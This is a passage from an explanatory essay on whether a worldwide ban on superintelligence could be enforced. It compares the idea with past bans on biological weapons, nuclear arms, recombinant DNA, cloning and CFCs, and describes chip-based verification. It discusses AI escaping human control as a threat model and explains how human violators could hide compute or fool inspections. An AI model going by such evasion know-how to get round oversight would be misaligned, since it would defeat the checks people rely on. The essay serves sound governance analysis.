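Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to halt but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. At that rate, a government that banned a new model today could expect anyone with suitable hardware to be running something comparable in about four months.

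These lags measure how long followers take to reach a level that leaders have already reached. Followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, training on their models' answers and knowing that a method works. If the leaders stopped, followers would lose that help once they caught up and would have to find the next steps themselves. Six months is therefore an estimate of how soon the United States would lose its lead. A unilateral ban might delay superintelligence by more than that, but nobody has measured by how much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far today's frontier is from superintelligence.

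The short lead is a problem for milder measures too. If only American companies observed Amodei's waiting period, and they lost all that time, one 90-day wait would use up half of a six-month lead and a second would use up the rest. Amodei therefore combines his speed limit with controls on chip exports to China and an attempt to coordinate with the Chinese government. Anthropic says it has, on its own, put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

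### Washington and Beijing

President Trump hosted China's leader, Xi Jinping, on a state visit in September 2026. The White House then announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. According to Axios, the two governments also agreed to hold talks that Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Chinese officials call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Neither arrangement requires either country to slow its AI development or to let the other inspect its data centres.

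The Associated Press reported at the end of September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration has been more willing to keep American AI from foreigners. Miotti reports that in June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos model and from Fable 5, a scaled-back version released to the public. Anthropic had to disable both. The episode shows that the government can quickly halt the use of a model. But a government that withholds models from its rivals looks to Beijing much more like a competitor trying to win than a partner preparing to stop.

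In the game, the administration's public position fits a low estimate of *p*, little trust in China, or both. A hotline may build some trust by helping each side tell an accident from an attack, but it does not assure either side that the other has stopped training. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and Miotti sees very little interest in Washington in international cooperation.

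Support for restrictions is wider outside the two governments. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, have called for a ban. More than 150 legislators in Britain and Canada have warned of extinction and asked for binding limits. Their views would matter more in a wider treaty than in a deal between the United States and China. Joy thought earlier agreements to give up biological and chemical weapons showed that governments could make such a treaty.

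### The cost of a year's delay

Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that the world was cancelling the research that might save them. Joy had already argued that people should not pursue near-immortality without counting the added risk of extinction. Both were weighing the medical benefits of research against the risk of extinction, which can be compared in a calculation under some generous assumptions about the benefits.

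Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a safe superintelligence would end all those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 62 million more deaths. The delay could also save lives by lowering the risk of extinction. If we count only the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, each percentage point of reduction saves 83 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A drop from 10% to 9% would be enough, but a drop from 10% to 9.5% would not.

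Delay is easier to justify under less optimistic assumptions. If superintelligence still had a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a safe one had only an even chance of ending all deaths, launching a year earlier would save 40% as many people on average, and the break-even would fall to 0.3 percentage points.

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have dangerous surgery, and when. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance of everyone dying is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

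A gamble may raise average life expectancy and still be one that people would not or should not take. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. His later models allow for this reluctance and for people who care less about the distant future. Both adjustments can lengthen the best delay, but it stays between a few months and a few years across a wide range of assumptions.

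That result depends heavily on the death rate he assumes. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, his basic timing model gives a best delay of about eight months with a death rate of 2.5%. With a rate that starts at 0.75% and rises to 0.9% as today's population ages, the best delay is nearly ten years.

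The interests of people now living cannot easily justify a very long ban. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that 80 years might be enough time to prepare, but nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan, such a delay would benefit people now living only if launching superintelligence today carried a risk of extinction above roughly 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is that high. Someone who puts it at 10% or 20% could still favour a ban of several years, but would need another reason to support one that lasted a lifetime.

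The best time to launch also differs among people alive today. The old and the seriously ill would gain most from an early launch, because many of them will not survive a delay. Healthy young people can wait for a safer system. On Bostrom's analysis, a government that gave priority to the worst off would tend to favour an earlier launch, since people whose lives are short or miserable have less to lose.

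The result changes if future people count. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, whereas a delay would only postpone their benefits. If future people outnumbered those alive today by a thousand to one, the break-even would fall from 0.75 points to less than a thousandth of a point. Bostrom leaves this calculation out of his paper, but he notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best when future people are counted. Philosophers disagree about whether people who may never exist should count.

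But delay also has dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it would expose people to those threats for longer. If those threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a one-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points, regardless of how many future people are counted. McAleese concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous relative to other threats, and tends to increase it otherwise.

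The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's models assume that whoever chooses the launch date can keep to it. If a rival launches on the original date, a country that waits saves nobody from extinction, and if the rival is less careful, waiting may make extinction more likely. The break-even of 0.75 points applies only if everyone capable of building superintelligence stops for the year.

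## How earlier bans on technologies fared

Earlier bans on technologies have had mixed results, though they should have failed if Vinge was right that forbidding an advantageous technology only lets someone else get it first. Soviet scientists secretly worked on biological weapons for almost two decades under a treaty that outlawed them. But most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not, nobody is known to have cloned a person, and factories have almost stopped making the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer.

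### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to kill or injure people, animals or crops. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 without waiting for other countries. His advisers thought germs were slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain, which had also given up its programme, then proposed a treaty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft would have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

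The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer such weapons. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The armed forces wanted weapons for a major war. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, Soviet biologists also had a motive, because their field had fallen behind and promising new weapons let them bring genetic engineering into their laboratories. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 sites. At least seven plants could together have begun making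 thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order.

Outsiders had clues about the Soviet programme but no proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The evidence became much stronger in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme, but Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told the scientist who delivered the written Soviet denial that "none of what is written here is true".

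Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Talks on opening Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote. In 2005 the US government accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme (Arms Control Today, 2005). It repeated the accusation in 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025), which Russia denies.

Without inspections, Moscow could not confirm that the Americans had stopped either. Until 1971, American agencies added to the doubt by using a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that a secret US programme had continued after 1969. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to cheat, but a less determined government might have believed the story and cheated out of fear.

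The ban may still have slowed the weapons' development. In 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of germs without genetic modifications, and nearly all the research followed directions already visible in the American programme before 1969. Soviet scientists might have advanced faster if American scientists had still been working on such weapons and publishing clues. But the slow progress might also be explained by the backwardness of Soviet biology, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

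The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system. Its members could not agree even on a programme of work or rules of procedure at their December 2025 meeting, according to the convention's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). A working group on strengthening the convention is due to finish in December 2026, and a review conference will consider its recommendations in 2027, according to Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026).

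### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In a debate in October 1960, John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). As president in March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Gard, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). These numbers were technically plausible, as *Nuclear Proliferation*, a Time essay from the 1960s, counted some 16 countries without nuclear weapons that already had the industry and technology to make them.

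By 1975 only six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing it. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises the first five countries to test nuclear weapons as nuclear powers and commits them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries do not divert material from civilian plants. A member can leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

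The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the small number of nuclear-armed states. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Sweden and Switzerland gave up because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil once the Cold War had ended, according to Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear protection. Kennedy's forecasts may also have been too high. Yusuf (2016) observes that few aspects of international security have been studied as closely and predicted as badly as nuclear proliferation.

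Inspectors have missed cheating on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a bomb elsewhere, and they learned the scale of the secret work only after the Gulf War of 1991. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It is the only country that has used the treaty's exit clause, according to Profile's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*.

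Iran could also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2026 its foreign ministry said it was still a member, but a senior legislator said parliament would quickly pass a law to withdraw if the leadership decided to, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. Iran has not let inspectors into nuclear sites damaged by the bombing of 2025 and 2026.

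The treaty has also done much more to limit who owns nuclear weapons than to remove them. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and expects the total to start rising after decades of decline. Three review conferences in a row have ended without an agreed final document.

### The halt on recombinant DNA experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, which then copied it. The technique, called recombinant DNA, promised a new way to study genes and make medicines. But some biologists worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease.

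In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Nobody inspected laboratories, but no breach became known. The field was small, and a scientist who ignored the request would have struggled to publish the results or keep the respect of colleagues.

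The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could proceed with precautions that matched the danger. They wanted riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and they kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and it loosened them over the following years as experience reduced the fears. By 1978 scientists had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

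Researchers did not always follow the later rules. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the institutes had not yet certified, and the public learned of it only months later. The Soviet weapons programme was a much larger exception. It aimed, among other things, to use the new genetics to make germs that resist antibiotics, the kind of work that Berg's committee had asked scientists to put off.

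### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a lamb cloned from an adult sheep. Many governments soon outlawed reproductive cloning, which would produce a baby with the same genes as an existing person. A few fertility doctors wanted to offer it to infertile couples, and in 2002 a company linked to a religious sect said it had produced a cloned baby but offered no proof. Almost 30 years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a human clone exists. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, so legal penalties cannot be the whole reason. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and few parents have much to gain from a clone.

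Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a child will pass the change on to later generations. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists showed that a bacterial defence system called CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

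China had ministry guidelines against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but no specific criminal penalty. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. He recruited couples in which the man had the virus, and his team forged an ethics approval. Regulators found out only when journalists reported his work in November 2018, after twin girls had been born. A third edited child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and had not stopped him.

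In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited or cloned embryos a separate crime. No other birth of an edited child has been confirmed since, but there is still commercial interest. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

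He Jiankui's experiment broke the rule against creating babies from gene-edited embryos, but it didn't make the practice common. Other scientists condemned it, and the children born from it pose no danger to anyone else. A ban on AI systems that could escape human control would have to prevent every violation, because a single such system could endanger other people.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Producers fought restrictions for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

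The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the twentieth century. Later amendments required rich countries to phase them out by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Governments report how much of each chemical they make, import and export, and members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The parties have phased out almost 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

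This ban was also broken. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Data from air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the rise to eastern China, where foam makers were using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Air measurements had exposed a breach that national reports missed, but this took about six years. By then the illegal emissions had done only modest harm, because the ozone layer responds to the total amount released over decades.

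### How AI compares

The entries below are rough judgements. The row on AI refers to building superintelligence, which nobody is known to have done.

| Technology | Advantage to a violator | Visibility | Capable actors | Substitute | Would a small violation defeat the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Uncertain in battle | Low | Dozens of states | Other weapons | Possibly, if the germ spreads |
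| Nuclear weapons | Large | High for tests, lower for secret plants | Dozens of states | An ally's protection | No, though each new owner adds danger |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974–75 | Some months' lead in research | Low until publication | A small number of laboratories | Other experiments, then safer methods | Possibly, on the fears of the time |
| Cloned or edited children | Fame or fees, with little military value | Low before birth | Many fertility clinics and laboratories | Embryo screening, donors or adoption | No |
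| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Lower costs | Low at the factory, high in the air | Many chemical makers | Other chemicals | No |
| Superintelligence | Potentially enormous, or fatal | High for large data centres, low for what they compute | Few today, probably more each year | Narrower AI for some uses | Yes, if one system could escape control |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in the advantage it offers whoever builds it. Companies also expect to profit from it. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture the benefits of nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares would put the builder's advantage at zero or less, since they expect the builder to die with everyone else.

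Miotti stresses that chip factories and data centres are few and large, which would make AI at least as visible as uranium enrichment. AI Impacts is less confident because a data centre training an AI model may look the same as one updating a search engine, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing.

Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but algorithmic progress keeps lowering the cost. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers the most useful counterargument, that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. Invention needs skilled people, capital and the prospect of legal profit, and countries that flout international rules rarely attract all of these. Copying needs less because the design already exists and the benefits are obvious. The Soviet biological weapons programme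 fits this claim because its scientists had a huge budget but mostly followed American ideas. A ban on superintelligence would aim to prevent an invention, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first atomic bomb and aimed to limit the spread of an existing one.

Maas found that states and companies had more often given up technologies that took a long time to assemble, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing in the meantime. AI developers, by contrast, can sell each improvement on the way to superintelligence. Maas wrote that control by a single institution and public aversion had also helped, and that AI lacked these features or had them only weakly. Public aversion to AI has grown since he wrote in August 2022, before ChatGPT, but the other features still look unfavourable to a ban.

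CFCs were much easier to give up because their substitutes cooled refrigerators just as well. Narrower systems such as AlphaFold could supply some of the medical benefits people hope to get from superintelligence. But they would not reassure a government that feared a rival's superintelligence, any more than better conventional weapons would reassure a country facing a nuclear-armed enemy. A non-nuclear country can rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, but under a worldwide ban on superintelligence, no ally could lawfully offer the equivalent.

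AI differs most from the successful cases in how much harm one violation could do. AI Impacts notes that two nuclear power stations produce about twice the waste of one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly and societies to build defences, would not accept that one system could do so much damage. If they are right, violations of a ban would do less harm, but a ban would also be less necessary.

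### The wider record of restraint

Five well-known cases are a small sample, and researchers have begun to collect more. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone might have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

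A small scientific community can hold back a field in its early stages, but one respected member can also reopen it. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet through geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet no country has done it. Climate scientists and campaigners discouraged even small experiments. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold.

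Restrictions on use can also slow development. Until about 1970, nuclear power stations became cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then cut construction, and engineers lost the chance to learn from it. Regulators had little reason to loosen the rules, since the public blames them for accidents but gives them little credit for cheap electricity. Restrictions on use would slow AI development less, because a laboratory can learn a lot from a model it never releases.

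The main reason to doubt AI Impacts' cases, which AI Impacts itself gives, is that the temptation to pursue these technologies may have been much smaller than their total benefit suggests. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines or more nuclear power, but it is unclear how much any one company or government would have gained.

Maas has gathered a broader list of about 160 candidates but warned that many needed further investigation. It includes radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years.

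Some entries describe technologies that stalled for reasons other than deliberate restraint. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to the masculine image of petrol cars, but weak batteries are an obvious alternative explanation. Soviet officials cancelled an early computer network amid rivalries within the government. Such cases show that technologies are not bound to arrive on any fixed schedule, which counts against Vinge's broadest claim. They are much weaker evidence on whether a government could suppress a technology that powerful people wanted and knew how to build.

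The record is biased in several directions. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that states built and forget those they only planned, so restraint is probably more common than it seems. But a list of abandoned projects can exaggerate restraint if many of them would never have worked. Governments also tend to agree to bans that require little sacrifice. Nixon gave up biological weapons that his generals did not much want, and chemical companies accepted the end of CFCs more readily once they could sell replacements. The success of those bans is therefore a poor guide to how well a ban on something more valuable would work.

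Undiscovered cheating makes bans look more effective than they are. A list of successful bans compiled in 1978 could have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because evidence of Soviet cheating came only later, with the Sverdlovsk leak in 1979 and the first major defection in 1989. Some bans that look successful in 2026 may look different once another insider reveals violations. A cloned child could easily be kept secret but a nuclear test could not, so the low number of nuclear states is stronger evidence that a ban has worked than the absence of known clones.

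### Delay and prevention

While a ban still holds, nobody can tell whether the ban has prevented a technology or only delayed it. Human cloning, for example, may never happen, or it may become routine in 2060.

Most of the successful bans only delayed a technology or partly limited it. Scientists lifted most of their halt on recombinant DNA experiments after seven months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear states low but did not stop it from rising. The Montreal Protocol came closest to ending a practice altogether, but it replaced chemicals that were already widely used rather than stopping an invention.

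A partial limit is very useful when harm grows with the number of violators. A world with nine nuclear states, for example, is probably safer than one with 25. A partial limit is much less useful if the first violator can do irreversible harm. Four countries built their first nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect: India, South Africa (which later dismantled its bombs), Pakistan and North Korea. If a single new nuclear state had been enough to defeat the treaty's purpose, the treaty would have failed after four years, when India exploded its first device in 1974. India did not violate the treaty, because it had never signed it.

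The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Berg's committee asked for time to assess a particular danger, and biologists needed only months to agree on precautions. Chemical companies used the years before the CFC deadlines to develop replacements. A pause on advanced AI would have to last until researchers could make the technology safe, and nobody knows whether that would take years or decades.

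Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would have to hold even as breaking it became cheaper. Gene editing is the closest precedent. CRISPR made embryo editing feasible for many laboratories, and about six years later one scientist with a small team had used it to create a gene-edited child.

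## How violations could be detected

He Jiankui kept his experiment secret because he needed only a small team and ordinary laboratory equipment. Training a frontier model still takes a huge building full of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. At half their maximum speed, 115,000 H100 chips would need about a hundred days to do that much arithmetic, and they would draw roughly as much electricity as 100,000 homes. Proposals for catching violators of an AI ban therefore concentrate on chips.

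### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. People can copy data and algorithms in minutes and send them anywhere, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make. TSMC and ASML are bottlenecks, and so are the suppliers of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Inspectors could watch these few suppliers much more easily than they could watch every programmer. However, Scher and colleagues caution that China has begun to build its own supply chain.

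*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares AI chips with nuclear material. Both have civilian and military uses, are expensive and come from a few producers, and inspectors can count them. But nuclear material is radioactive, so a detector at a border can find it inside a closed lorry. Chips give off no such signal, so customs officers have to open the crate to find them.

Finding the chips is also only half the task, because an existing chatbot and a forbidden training run can use the same ones.

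### The steps in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft agreement measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* compares a group of 16 H100s to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory.

Governments would begin by locating existing chips. They would order owners to declare them, check the declarations against the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, and inspect suspicious buildings. They could also buy chips from owners who did not want the trouble of keeping them. Foreign inspectors would accompany the domestic authorities, because a government might deliberately overlook its own secret project.

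Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and sale until technicians installed it in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, with cameras and inspectors added. Owners of smaller groups of chips would move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do. Scher and colleagues count chips as one group if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or have links between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Otherwise an owner could split a large group into several small ones on paper.

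The last step is to check what the chips are doing. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work. If they could not tell whether a facility was obeying the rules, its operator would have to switch the chips off.

According to the draft, the search would probably start with the largest sites. In the table, each H100 runs at half its maximum speed. The maximum is about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so developers who use them reach the limit sooner.

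| Group size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 16-bit | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 8-bit | Target for registering groups of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 231 days | 116 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 4 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each group of chips would be monitored by about the time it could first finish a forbidden run, except at the largest sites, which intelligence agencies probably know about already. But the draft is inconsistent about the smallest groups. Its articles give each country 120 days to find and register everything above 16 H100-equivalents, while its appendix allows two years. Two years seems more realistic, because the draft also says that groups of fewer than 100 chips would be hard to find.

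### Undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. They think inspectors could keep control of chips they know about, and of new chips from known factories, even if a treaty set a much lower compute threshold. They expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first.

By one estimate, reliable detection is limited to facilities with at least about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw some 10 megawatts. Such a facility can fit in a 2,000-square-metre building but needs large cooling equipment. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual from above. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s can fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

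In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of other businesses use a comparable amount. A violator could also hide the signs, for example by putting the chips inside an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

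Under MIRI's draft, a country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, which would give inspectors access within 24 hours. But no country would have to accept more than 20 a year. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the search to 2,000 buildings in one country, inspectors would need a century to visit them all. The executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would also have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

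### Smuggled chips

The enforcement of American export controls offers some evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had still brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s by late 2025. Even 100,000 would be almost enough to train Grok 4 in a hundred days, if one owner had them all.

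Prosecutors have found much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or between 0.5% and 5% of the estimated total. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged in November 2025 that a group had sent 400 older A100 chips to China in two shipments before investigators stopped a third and a fourth.

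These cases are not enough to calculate a detection rate, because investigators learn about the schemes that fail and a single prosecution covers only part of what they have caught. The estimate of the total number of smuggled chips also spans a tenfold range. But the figures suggest that most smuggled chips reached their buyers and that officials often learned of a shipment only after it had arrived.

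A treaty might do better, because factories would register every new chip and Chinese police would help look for missing ones. That help would be of little use if the Chinese or American government were running the secret project, and inspectors would then depend on old sales records. Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

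### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a known site have to verify how the chips are used without learning military or commercial secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

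Inspectors could combine the power sensors with reruns of declared jobs. The operator declares every job and keeps its code, its data and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors choose a stretch between two snapshots at random and repeat it on chips they trust. If the result differs, the declaration was false. The sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done, since a hidden job would also use electricity. Inspectors need to rerun only a sample. If an operator has falsified 3% of the stretches, rerunning 100 at random has a 95% chance of including at least one false stretch. Researchers still need ways to recognise code and data that an operator has designed to fool such a check.

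In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many small sites. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special monitoring hardware and build a neutral data centre that both sides had checked.

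*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains how that data centre would protect secrets. While a company trains a model, the monitoring hardware records a short digital fingerprint of the code and data. The fingerprint reveals nothing about their content. The company later brings the original code and data to the neutral data centre. If their fingerprint matches the recorded one, the company has not substituted something harmless. A computer there then runs tests that both sides have agreed on and releases only the results.

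Some of this technology already exists. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic to run mutually inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. They relied on confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret while the chip processes it. Harack thinks the feature is good enough for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to resist the American or Chinese government.

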